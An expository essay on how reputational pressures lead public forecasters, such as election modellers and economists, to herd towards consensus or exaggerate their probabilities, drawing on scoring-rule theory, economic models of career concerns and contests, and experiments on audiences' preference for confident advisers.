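# Reputational penalties for forecasters who assign real probability to unpopular outcomes

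## What an honest public probability is, and how reputation can distort it

A public forecaster publishes estimates of future outcomes, such as who will win an election, how fast an economy will grow, or when a machine will be able to do a given job. Pollsters, election modellers, economists, financial analysts and AI researchers all publish forecasts, and many of them include probabilities. Their forecasts also earn them a reputation, which can be very valuable. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) gives the example of Alan Greenspan, who spent most of his career running a New York firm that sold economic forecasts and research before he joined the Federal Reserve.

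A forecaster's honest probability is the one she believes, not adjusted for how people will receive it. Stating it can hurt her reputation when she gives real weight to an unpopular outcome, meaning one that a particular audience does not want or considers foolish to take seriously. This reputational penalty can be a loss of standing, work, access or safety, and it can follow from the forecast itself or from how it turned out.

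How much this matters depends on what pushes forecasters away from their honest probabilities and what happened to those who resisted. A further question is what both imply for public forecasts about AI. These include AI timelines, which are probability distributions over the date at which AI reaches a stated capability, and probabilities of catastrophe. Readers have to judge most of these forecasts long before the outcomes are known.

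### A probability for something that happens once

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) treats a probability, such as a 30% chance that a candidate wins an election, as the forecaster's degree of belief given the information available when he makes the forecast. It cannot be a count of how often the candidate wins, because the election happens only once. On this reading, nobody has to worry about the "true" probability of an event. Two forecasters with different information can honestly state different numbers, and either can change his number the next day without having made a mistake.

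A forecast of 50% is a forecast like any other. The blog post *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) makes this point in reply to two critics, Recht and Weatherby, who called 2024 the year the election forecasters gave up. It argues that a bookmaker who offers even odds on two well-matched teams has not given up, and neither has the National Weather Service when it forecasts a 50% chance of rain. The post adds that the bookmaker's line isn't purely his estimate of the game, because it is partly a guess at what will draw equal money on both sides. Published numbers often have a second purpose of this kind.

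Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes three ways a forecast can be good. It can match the forecaster's judgment, match events, or benefit the people who act on it. Murphy calls the first of these consistency, and an honest probability is a consistent one. Only the forecaster can check consistency directly, which is why much of the evidence on distortion has to be indirect.

### Calibration, and why one outcome settles so little

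Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so an event with a 30% forecast can happen or not happen without showing that the forecaster was wrong. A single outcome can refute a forecast only if it was 0% or 100%.

The statistics blog post *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) says that a modeller who gives a candidate a 70% chance in each of ten election cycles should get three of them wrong. It adds that if all ten come out right, the 70% was wrong, which is slightly too strong, since that would happen by luck about 3% of the time. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that with so few outcomes, any success rate between about 50% and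 90% would fit ten honest forecasts of 70%.

With more data, calibration can reveal a forecaster's habits. Gelman and his co-authors read from a chart of FiveThirtyEight's record that political events the site, founded by Nate Silver, had put at 20% happened about 14% of the time, and events it had put at 80% happened about 88% of the time. A cautious forecaster who kept her probabilities closer to 50% than necessary would produce this pattern. They give it little weight because the forecasts, though numerous, come from only a few election years.

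Good calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds, so a grade for forecasts has to measure more than calibration. As Dawid notes, a forecaster who announced the long-run frequency of rain every day would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

### The Brier score

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score most people now use to grade probability forecasts. He worried that verification schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they thought.

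The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for every category, including both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives scores twice as large. In his example, which uses the original scale, ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been calibrated but uninformative, and would rightly have scored much worse, at 0.42.

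To see how honesty affects the score, suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening. In practice, nobody can observe this true probability. Forecaster A says 30% and forecaster B says 5%.

| | A says 30% | B says 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the event happens (30% of the time) | 0.49 | 0.9025 |
| Score if it does not (70% of the time) | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| Expected score | 0.21 | 0.2725 |

A has the better expected score, and this doesn't depend on the particular figures. If the chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term. The second is the squared difference between her forecast and the true probability, and it is zero only when she states p. For B it is 0.25², or 0.0625, which is exactly the difference between the two expected scores. A forecaster who doesn't know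 p can substitute her own belief, and by the same algebra she expects the best score when she states that belief. A scoring rule is proper if stating her honest probability gives the forecaster the best expected score, and strictly proper if, as here, no other statement does equally well. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that such rules encourage forecasters to be both careful and honest.

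B still looks better 70% of the time. When the event doesn't happen, B's 5% is closer to the result than A's 30%, and anyone who checks only that one forecast will conclude that A was alarmist. A makes up for this when the event does happen, because her advantage then (0.4125) is nearly five times B's usual one (0.0875). Brier thought that a forecaster who gave only zeros and ones would soon find he was "fooling nobody but himself". That is true of someone with a long run of scored forecasts, but a forecaster whose audience remembers only one election can fool many people.

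A single outcome gives some evidence about which forecaster to believe. If the event happens, the evidence favours A by a factor of six, because A gave it a 30% probability and B gave it 5%. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours B by a factor of only about 1.36, because B gave that result 95% and A gave it 70%. A sensible reader would therefore move well towards A if the event happens, but barely towards B if it doesn't. A reader who declares B vindicated whenever nothing happens is treating weak evidence as strong.

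### Herding and exaggeration

Suppose the published forecasts for next year's economic growth average 2%. That average is the consensus (the median would also work), and a forecast far from it is an outlier. One economist's own view, based only on her own research, is 4%. She knows the other economists have seen evidence she hasn't, so she gives their opinion some weight and arrives at an adjusted view. In the model that Marinovic and colleagues use, an honest forecast is an average of public information and the forecaster's private information, each weighted by its precision. If the two are equally precise, her adjusted view is 3%. If her research is three times as precise as the public information, it is 3.5%.

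Herding means moving a published forecast closer to the consensus than the forecaster's evidence warrants. That evidence includes what she has learned from other people's forecasts, so it is reasonable for her to go from 4% to 3% because the others probably know something. If she then goes down to 2.5% because 3% would look odd, she is herding. Exaggeration means moving a forecast further from the consensus, or closer to 0% or 100%, than the evidence warrants. An outsider who sees only a forecast of 3.5% can't tell whether it is honest or exaggerated, because that depends on how good the forecaster's research is.

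Other writers have used different names for the two views. The wiki entry *Independent impression* traces the distinction to a 2008 blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression", and in 2017 Gregory Lewis wrote of "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". Robin Hanson objected early on that the line is blurry, since much of what people count as their own evidence is something they once looked up. Still, it helps to label which view a number expresses, because a reader who averages ten views already adjusted for other people's opinions may be counting the same few opinions several times.

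Pollsters can herd without changing their numbers. *Election Polling Resources*, from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), uses "herding" both for statistical adjustments that bring a poll into line with existing ones and for deciding whether to release a poll after comparing it with the others. When a pollster withholds an outlier, the published polls agree more closely than the full set of polls conducted.

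The economist Dario Perkins describes a well-known recipe for exaggeration. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *This one quick trick will allow you to become a star forecaster* (2020), he advises anyone who wants to be famous for bold calls to give every one of them a 40% chance. The figure is higher than anyone else's, so clients must listen, and it is below half, so nobody can complain if the predicted event, such as Greece leaving the euro, doesn't happen. This works because nobody scores the forecasts. If the honest probability is 5%, saying 40% worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.12.

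A forecaster can also herd and exaggerate at the same time. In November 2016, as FiveThirtyEight recounted after the vote, other models tracked by the *New York Times* gave Donald Trump a 15%, 8%, 2% and less than 1% chance of winning. A modeller who believed 30% but published 5% would have moved towards both the consensus and certainty.

### Unpopular with whom, and penalised for what

FiveThirtyEight gave Trump 29%. According to *Not all forecasters got it wrong*, its model allowed for the possibility that the polls in every state were off in the same direction, which was a large part of why it did better than its rivals. The site took "weeks of abuse" before the election from people who thought the number too high. In 2012, Silver had been criticized for rating a Republican's chances too low. A week before that election he gave Mitt Romney one chance in four, and the columnist Dylan Byers,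 whom Knight Science Journalism quotes at length, wrote that if Romney won it would be hard to keep putting faith in Silver's predictions. The 2016 forecast also divided commentators after the result was known. The day after the vote, *Not all forecasters got it wrong* praised the 29%, while Quanta Magazine's *Why (Almost) Everyone Was Wrong* (2016) said that only Donald Trump had forecast the election correctly.

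The abuse before the vote was a penalty for stating the probability at all. Accuracy cannot prevent this kind of penalty because it comes before the outcome. When the forecast event is decades away, it may be the only penalty the forecaster experiences in their lifetime.

*Quanta*'s verdict instead penalises forecasters for being on the wrong side of the outcome. It put Silver in the same sentence as Sam Wang, a neuroscientist who had given Hillary Clinton a 98% chance. Silver's 29% for Trump earned a Brier penalty of 0.50, while Wang's implied 2% earned 0.96, but both had put Trump's chances below half, and many readers judged them only on that. Bob Garfield, interviewing Silver for WNYC Studios' *Can We Trust the Polls?*, recalled that "a lot of people wanted to run you out of Dodge"; Silver replied that 30% is "kind of a lot".

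Experimental evidence supports this. In Collins and Mandel (2019), *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, 258 people read about a financial adviser who called a rise in a stock likely or unlikely, or gave it a 70% or 20% chance. After learning what the stock did, they rated the adviser's credibility at 6.97 on average when the forecast had favoured the actual outcome and 3.92 when it had not, though a single forecast could not have shown much either way. In the story, they had also gained or lost money by following the advice, so some of the gap may reflect gratitude and resentment. Fear of this penalty can stop people from forecasting at all. Gelman and colleagues write in their 2020 election paper that one of them built a presidential model in 1992 and did not repeat the exercise, partly because "one bad-luck election could make us look like fools."

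A forecaster can also be penalised for having been right when the group was wrong. Suppose an event happens that she put at 30% and all her colleagues put at 5%. Her presence reminds them that they dismissed her. They can reply that 5% events do happen and that she was lucky. That is a fair point, since she would have needed the same defence if the event had not happened. The outcome was six times as likely under her forecast as under theirs, which favours hers, but her colleagues don't have to take that into account, and a better forecast would not have protected her from the penalty.

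## Working out which way a forecaster's incentives push

Some rewards pull a forecaster towards the consensus and others push her away from it, so knowing that she cares about her reputation isn't enough to predict what she will do. The most famous account of the pull towards consensus is in John Maynard Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), which describes an investor who buys for the long term with money that a committee, board or bank oversees. Most people will think him eccentric and rash. If he succeeds, they will only become surer that he is rash, and if he fails in the short run, which is very likely, they will show him little mercy. Keynes concludes that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally."

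Keynes offers this as worldly wisdom but doesn't explain why a sensible board would think less of an investor who had just made it money. Economists have since modeled when people would react this way, and in several of the models ambitious forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate rather than conform.

### When agreement looks like ability

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their standing in the labour market can do best by copying other managers and ignoring substantial evidence of their own. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on that paper, set out the model in detail. Two managers decide in turn whether to make an investment that will prove profitable or unprofitable. Each has private evidence, which is either favourable or unfavourable. A smart manager's evidence is informative, and a dumb manager's is noise.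 Nobody, including the managers, knows which managers are smart. Employers see both decisions and the result, then revise their opinion of each manager. The managers care only about that opinion.

Scharfstein and Stein also assume that smart managers tend to receive the same evidence, while dumb managers' evidence is unrelated to anyone else's. When two managers disagree, employers therefore doubt both of them, whoever turns out to be right.

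Some invented numbers illustrate how strong this effect can be. Suppose that half of all managers are smart, that smart managers all see the same evidence, and that this evidence is right 60% of the time. A dumb manager's evidence is a coin toss. The investment looked 50-50 beforehand. The first manager declines it, which reveals that his evidence was bad, but the second manager's evidence is good. If employers take the second manager's decision at face value, they will end up with one of these probabilities that he is smart:

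| | He turns out right | He turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| He agrees with the first manager | 62% | 57% |
| He disagrees with the first manager | 40% | 27% |

Keynes's remark is literally true here, because failing conventionally leaves the second manager at 57%, while succeeding unconventionally leaves him at 40%, below the 50% he started with. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so he still thinks the investment is 50-50. He can expect an average of about 60% from agreeing and 33% from disagreeing, so he copies the first manager.

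If smart managers' evidence were right 80% of the time, a second manager who disagreed with the first and was right would be judged 53% likely to be smart, compared with 46% if he copied the first and both were wrong. He would still copy, because disagreeing and being wrong would lower that figure to 13%. Keynes's ranking, which puts failing conventionally above succeeding unconventionally, holds only in fields where even able people are often wrong together.

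Employers may realise that the second manager would have copied the first regardless of his own evidence. They then learn nothing from his copying, and his reputation stays at 50%. If they would take dissent at face value, dissenting would lower his reputation to 33% on average, so he still has no reason to dissent, and nobody learns what his evidence was.

Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this result mostly doesn't depend on smart managers' evidence being correlated, although Scharfstein and Stein had thought it did. Correlation seemed essential because of a special case in which the investment looks exactly 50-50 at the start. In that case, a second manager with independent evidence is indifferent between copying the first and dissenting. But if the investment looks slightly better than even at the start and the first manager makes it, a second manager with unfavorable evidence returns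 to the initial view that it will probably pay off. He invests too, because managers look smart when they turn out right. This kind of herding is certain to start if the line of managers is long enough. Correlated evidence strengthens the incentive to herd.

A public forecaster resembles the second manager when others have published before her and her audience can't judge her evidence directly. The pull toward their forecasts should be especially strong among economists who all study the same official statistics, because the audience expects competent people to read them the same way. It should be weaker for a forecaster known to have an unusual source, since nobody expects her evidence to match anyone else's.

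### Following others sincerely

Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) observe in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that "herd" again became a pejorative term in finance after a series of financial crises. But people can follow a crowd without caring how they look. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models of this behavior, which is usually called an information cascade.

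Suppose ten investors decide in turn whether to buy shares in a mine with their own money. Each has one piece of evidence, all equally reliable, and can see what earlier investors did but not why. The first two buy. The third has unfavorable evidence, but he infers that the first two probably had favorable evidence, and two pieces outweigh one, so he buys. The fourth knows that the third would have bought regardless, so she learns nothing from his purchase and is in the same position he was. She buys too, and so does everyone after her. If the first two were misled, all ten will be wrong, even though the last eight may have had enough evidence between them to see the mistake.

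None of these investors is misrepresenting anything. After adjusting his view, the third investor believes the mine is a good buy, so he isn't herding in the sense of moving closer to the consensus than his evidence warrants. Scharfstein and Stein's manager, by contrast, may copy a decision that he would advise against if the money were his. Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment shows that cascades can form where nobody has a reputational reason to copy, and that managers can copy for their reputations where an investor with the same information would not.

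The two processes need different remedies. If people publish their own views alongside their adjusted ones, later forecasters can use the evidence that a cascade would have hidden. This doesn't help much with a forecaster who fears for her job, because she can also shade the view she presents as her own. Cascades should also be weaker when people publish probabilities, because others can infer more about the strength of someone's evidence from a change from 20% to 24% than from a decision to buy or not buy.

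### Trying to look well informed

Reputation can distort a forecast even when there is nobody to copy. In the first of two models in *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), forecasters publish simultaneously, so none can copy another. They share a prior, an expectation based on public information, and each also has her own research. Once the outcome is known, clients use it and her forecast to judge how good her research was.

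In the earlier example, the economist's honest forecast is 3%, halfway between the public expectation of 2% and the 4% her own research points to. Clients who expect honesty can work backwards from 3% to the 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, so she expects her research to look one point too high once actual growth is known. She would rather clients think her research had pointed to 3%, so she publishes 2.5%, the forecast an honest economist with that research would have published.

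If an honest forecast puts weight w on the forecaster's own research and the rest on the prior, the shaded forecast puts weight w² on that research. Since w is below 1, the shaded forecast is always closer to the prior than the honest one. If w is three quarters, an economist who believes 3.5% would publish about 3.1%.

This shading works only if her clients trust her. If they expected it, they would correct for it, and she would have to shade further to fool them. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no stable arrangement lets clients recover her research exactly. In the simplest stable arrangement, she reveals only whether her research came out above or below the public expectation. If public information and her research each have a standard deviation of one percentage point, her clients can infer only a forecast of about 2.6% or about 1.4%. An economist whose research pointed to 4% and one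 whose research pointed to 2.1% would both convey a forecast of about 2.6%. Sophisticated clients therefore get forecasts that are vague but not biased towards the public expectation. Ottaviani and Sørensen add that the bias can persist when clients are less than fully rational, or when the forecaster also cares about accuracy.

Clients could avoid this problem by committing in advance to judge her only by the size of her error. Her best forecast would then be the honest 3%. The distortion arises because clients try to infer her talent from the forecast, which gives her a reason to adjust it to look more talented.

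A laboratory experiment gives the theory some support, though it also found behaviour that the standard theory doesn't predict. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had evaluators rate reporters by comparing each report with the outcome. Reporters were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, because a weak prior influences reports less. They were also more truthful when evaluators assumed that every report was truthful. In the 2006 model, forecasters benefit from shading their reports because the audience trusts them, so the effect of trust seems to depend on the setting.

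### Knowing one's own ability, and career stage

A forecaster is pulled towards the prior only if she knows no more about her own talent than her clients do. A talented forecaster has better research and rightly gives it more weight, so her honest forecasts depart further from public expectations. If she knows she is talented, she can signal it by departing even further from them. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that young forecasters should therefore be cautious, since they have had little chance to learn how good they are, and that older ones should exaggerate.

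Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, a manager makes a series of investment decisions on one project and wants to look like a fast learner. Early on, he exaggerates his information, because a large move suggests he has learned a lot. Later he becomes too reluctant to change his investments when new information arrives, because a large change would suggest his earlier decisions were mistaken.

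The two predictions rest on different assumptions. Prendergast and Stole's manager makes repeated decisions about the same project, and the people judging him never learn the true state of affairs, whereas those judging Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecaster eventually do. An economist who predicts a new year's growth every December is more like the forecaster. Someone who has spent twenty years publishing a probability for the same distant event is more like the manager, and her audience should worry that she updates too little. Age is a poor guide to which way a forecaster's incentives push unless the audience also knows whether she has an old position to defend.

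### Illustration: a penalty for distance from the consensus

A simple formula shows how far a penalty for standing apart would move a published probability. Suppose that a forecaster cares about her Brier score but also pays a reputational penalty of λ times the squared distance between her published number, r, and the consensus, c. The Greek letter λ (lambda) measures how much the penalty matters to her compared with accuracy. If she believes q, the part of her expected loss that she can control is

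(r − q)² + λ(r − c)².

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives her best report:

r = (q + λc)/(1 + λ).

The forecaster publishes a weighted average of her belief and the consensus, where λ is the weight on the consensus divided by the weight on her belief. If she believes 30%, the consensus is 5% and λ is 1, she publishes 17.5%. With λ at 0.25 she publishes 25%, and with λ at 4 she publishes 10%.

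Moving from 30% to 17.5% worsens her expected Brier score by about 0.016 but reduces her reputational penalty from about 0.063 to 0.016. The first few points of shading have especially little effect on accuracy. Moving from 30% to 29% worsens her expected score by only 0.0001, so even a forecaster who cares a great deal about accuracy will shade a little.

A reader who knew λ could undo the shading. With λ equal to 1, doubling the published number and subtracting the consensus turns 17.5% back into 30%. In practice nobody knows λ, and it surely differs between forecasters. If everyone in a group faces the same penalty for departing from the group's average, the average doesn't move, because the forecasts above it fall by the same total amount as those below it rise. But with λ equal to 1, each forecast's gap from the average halves, so the public sees the right average and far too much agreement.

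The formula also assumes that the penalty grows smoothly with distance. Some audiences may tolerate anything up to 10% and be equally outraged by anything higher. A forecaster who believes 30% would then have no reason to publish 17.5%, since she would suffer the outrage anyway. She would publish 10% if avoiding the outrage mattered more to her than the 0.04 she would lose in expected Brier score, and 30% otherwise.

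### Contests and publicity

Prizes push forecasters away from the consensus. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's second model, a very large number of forecasters publish at once and whoever comes closest to the outcome wins. Their example is the *Wall Street Journal*'s twice-yearly survey, which typically led to an article about the most accurate economist of the previous six months. A forecaster wants to be right when few others are, and her rivals cluster around the public expectation because they all give it some weight. If she moves slightly further from that expectation than her honest forecast, her chance of being right hardly changes, since her honest forecast is at the flat top of her bell curve of possible outcomes, but the number of rivals she would share the prize with starts falling at once.

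If her rivals are honest, the economist with an honest forecast of 3% should publish 4%, the number she would give if she ignored public information altogether. But her rivals have the same incentive. Once they spread out as well, she has less to gain from standing apart. If ρ is the precision of each forecaster's research divided by that of the public information, they settle on giving their own research a weight of

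(√(ρ² + 4ρ) − ρ)/2.

With equal precision, ρ is 1 and the weight is about 0.62, against an honest 0.5. She publishes about 3.2%.

Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that a rational observer would look at the size of a forecaster's error as well as their ranking. They suggest that contests persist because people have limited attention for forecasters and find it easier to remember who came first than how far off everyone was.

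Forecasters in that model have different research, but Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that publicity can lead even forecasters who agree completely to publish different forecasts. Some customers use forecasts intensively and monitor their accuracy closely. Others use them occasionally and go to whoever did best last time. In the model's earlier working paper version, a forecaster loses pay in proportion to her squared error, and everyone who named the exact result shares a publicity bonus.

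Suppose that only publicity counts and that fifty forecasters all agree on the chances of each growth rate:

| Growth | Probability | Forecasters naming it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 20% | 10 |
| 2% | 40% | 20 |
| 3% | 20% | 10 |
| 4% | 10% | 5 |

Each of the twenty forecasters predicting 2% growth has a 40% chance of sharing the bonus with nineteen others, and each of the five predicting 0% has a 10% chance of sharing it with four. Each therefore expects a fiftieth of the bonus and has no reason to change forecast. The public sees five economists predicting no growth and five predicting a boom, though all fifty believe the same thing. When employers also reward accuracy, the forecasts move closer to the centre, and the people whose pay depends most on publicity make the forecasts furthest from it. The average forecast is still right if the probabilities are symmetric, as they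 are here.

This kind of publicity was valuable. Laster and colleagues' working paper describes how *Business Week* printed a write-up and photograph of its most accurate forecaster, and how the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators held an annual dinner in the winner's honour. When Lawrence Meyer was up for a seat on the Federal Reserve's board in 1996, newspapers mentioned that his firm had twice produced the newsletter's top forecast. Journalists had little reason to name the worst forecasters, because firms supplied their forecasts for free and might have stopped doing so. A bold forecast could therefore bring a forecaster great benefit at little risk. The pressure to exaggerate would have been weaker if journalists had covered failures as enthusiastically as successes.

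### Rivalry over probabilities

Those contests concern single figures, such as a growth rate. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, study forecasters who publish probabilities and want to beat a rival as well as earn a good score under a proper scoring rule. They find that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate her probabilities towards 0% or 100%. She can then look overconfident even if her beliefs are perfectly calibrated, and a client who takes her numbers at face value will be overconfident. A client who understands the rivalry can correct for the exaggeration.

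Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give a simple case in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. One forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance, her rival says 90%, and the better score wins. If she says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says anything above 90%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance, so she has an incentive to exaggerate. If her rival had said 60%, she could have been honest and still had an 80% chance of winning, by her own estimate. The distortion therefore depends on her rival's forecast as well as on her own belief.

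A larger field makes the incentive stronger. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, nine forecasters all say 30%, and a tenth forecaster also believes the chance is 30%. One prize goes to the best score on this event, and a random draw settles ties.

- If she says 30%, all ten tie, and she wins a tenth of the prize on average.
- If she says 29%, she wins outright when the event doesn't happen, which is 70% of the time.

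She has multiplied her chance of winning by seven, while worsening her expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

If her rivals expected her to say 29%, they would say 28%, and the forecasts would keep falling until they reached 0%. But if all ten forecasters said 0%, one of them could give a higher number and win alone when the event happened. One stable outcome has seven forecasters at 0% and three at 100%. Each then wins a tenth of the time, and nobody can do better by changing their forecast. None of the ten publishes the 30% they all believe, but their published forecasts average exactly 30%.

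Real contestants do reason like this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games, run by the machine-learning platform Kaggle. In an interview quoted by Witkowski and colleagues, he said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Keynes had described something similar in a newspaper competition to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. Entrants there also tried to predict their rivals' choices, but to match them rather than beat them, because the prize went to whoever came closest to the average choice.

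Changing the scoring formula doesn't solve this. Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can't always make honesty strictly better than every alternative if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner, with no element of chance. A forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, but there are only finitely many ways to award the prize, so some different forecasts must lead to the same result.

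Exaggeration can nevertheless help someone who averages the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite work by Lichtendahl and others showing that, when forecasters share public information and each has private information, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. Honest forecasters all include the same public information, so a simple average gives it too much weight, and exaggeration offsets this. Better ways of combining forecasts can correct for the excess weight and still benefit from honest inputs.

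### Trying not to look like a partisan

An honest forecaster may also misreport because her audience suspects her of taking sides. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who wants what the decision maker wants, so she has no immediate reason to lie. The decision maker can't be sure of this, because some advisers are biased in favour of one decision. If an honest adviser's evidence supports that decision, recommending it will make her look biased.

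Suppose a fifth of advisers are biased and always say that a risk is high. The rest are unbiased and say what they believe, which is correct 80% of the time. The risk is equally likely to be high or low. A listener who hears "high" raises his probability that the adviser is biased from 20% to 33%. If the risk then proves to be low, he raises it to 56%. If the risk proves to be high, the probability is still 24%, above the original 20%, because a biased adviser would also have said "high". An adviser who says "low" shows that she is unbiased, even if she is wrong about the risk. Unbiased advisers who care enough about appearing unbiased will therefore sometimes say "low" when they believe "high". This leaves fewer unbiased advisers among those who say "high", so listeners have even more reason to suspect anyone who says it.

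Morris shows that if an adviser cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. This can happen even when, as in a repeated version of the model, she cares about her reputation only because she wants her honest advice to influence later decisions. She may therefore misreport today to keep people listening, and a forecaster could easily consider this responsible.

The direction of this distortion depends on which bias the audience suspects. If clients suspect a bank's economist of talking up the market, the economist may publish a forecast that is too gloomy. A forecaster in a field with well-known alarmists may publish a probability of disaster that is too low. Either forecaster may be moving away from the consensus, if it leans the same way as the suspected bias.

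Other ideological audiences reward agreement. The consensus penalty formula applies to them if c is the probability the audience wants to hear. If λ is 1, a forecaster who believes 30% and whose followers want to hear 60% would publish 45%. Two readers can therefore expect opposite distortions from the same forecaster if one thinks she is trying to please her followers and the other thinks she is trying not to look like one of them.

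### Matching the reward to the distortion

Most forecasters respond to several rewards at once, so Marinovic and colleagues treat reputation, contests and bias in a single framework. An economist's salary may depend on looking competent and their public profile on being quoted, and these rewards push forecasts in opposite directions. The table shows which direction to expect when one reward dominates.

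| Main reward | Expected distortion | Assumptions behind the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Salary that depends on seeming able | Towards the consensus | She knows no more about her ability than her employer does, and the employer takes her forecasts at face value. If she knows she is good, she may exaggerate. If only the size of her errors affects her pay, she should be honest. |
| A contest with one prize | Away from the crowd, with probabilities moving towards 0% or 100% | Only the ranking matters to her, and she can roughly predict what her rivals will say. |
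| Media attention | Away from the consensus, towards outcomes that few others have named | Journalists celebrate whoever was right and soon forget who was wrong. |
| An ideological audience that rewards agreement | Towards the number the audience wants | She loses more by disappointing the audience than by being inaccurate. |
| An ideological audience that suspects bias | Away from whatever the suspected partisans say | The audience can't tell honest forecasters from biased ones, and she wants to keep its trust. |

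## Predicting how an audience will judge a stated probability

Whether a forecaster gains by herding or exaggerating depends on what her audience rewards, which formal models mostly assume. Psychologists and economists have tested this by giving people advice and recording which advisers they trust, pay and follow. In some experiments, people preferred overconfident advisers, while in others they accepted honest uncertainty or even preferred it. The results depend largely on whether people can check an adviser's record and on how she words her uncertainty.

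### Why confidence sells

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. Both advisers gave probabilities that each of several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. His confidence made them think he knew more and, in the third experiment, that he had more often given probabilities above 50% to stocks that rose and below 50% to stocks that didn't. Price and Stone call this shortcut the confidence heuristic.

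The shortcut is often sensible, because people tend to give more precise answers on subjects they know well. But it gives advisers a reason to sound surer than they are. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had advisers try to sell their advice. The advisers were overconfident, which helped them make sales, and competing with one another made them more overconfident.

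A 2009 *New Scientist* report, *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, describes how Moore ran such a market. In each of eight rounds, volunteers who earned money for guessing strangers' weights from photographs bought advice from one of four advisers. They could see how confident each adviser was, but not the adviser's guess. The more confident advisers found more buyers, and the advice grew more precise over the rounds. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. When buyers could only take or leave a single adviser, this trend disappeared. A forecaster with rivals should therefore expect more pressure to sound certain than one who is her clients' only source.

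### What changes when people can see the record

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, also used photographs, but controlled both the advisers' confidence and their accuracy. In their first experiment, 184 people, mostly students, estimated a stranger's weight, saw an adviser's answer and could then revise their own. Some advisers claimed to be about 95% sure on average and others about 30% sure. Some gave five right answers in a row and others five wrong ones, and participants learned the true weight each time. A second experiment, with 377 people, compared participants who learned their adviser's accuracy for free with others who had to pay to find out or never found out.

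| What participants learned | Adviser's answers | Credibility if about 95% sure | Credibility if about 30% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights (first experiment) | Right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| True weights (first experiment) | Wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Adviser's accuracy (second experiment) | Right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Adviser's accuracy (second experiment) | Wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Nothing (second experiment) | Right or wrong | 3.54 | 3.20 |

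Confidence helped advisers regardless of their accuracy unless people could see their record, in which case it hurt those who were wrong. Participants who learned nothing about accuracy moved their estimates an average of 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's answer, but only 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's.

Participants penalized accurate advisers much less for underconfidence than they penalized inaccurate ones for overconfidence. A well-calibrated adviser who is 30% sure each time should get five answers right in a row only about once in 400 attempts, so advisers who said 30% and got all five right were as badly calibrated as the confident ones who kept failing. Participants in the first experiment marked the underconfident advisers down slightly, and in the second the difference was small enough to be chance. A forecaster whose audience checks their accuracy may therefore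 have a reason to be too cautious, because people notice overconfidence more than underconfidence.

Sah and colleagues also found that an adviser's confidence discourages people from checking the advice. Some participants had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback, and they could win at most two tickets on each photograph. Among these participants, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser got feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. An overconfident forecaster can therefore avoid scrutiny even when her record is available, if looking it up takes some effort.

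### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

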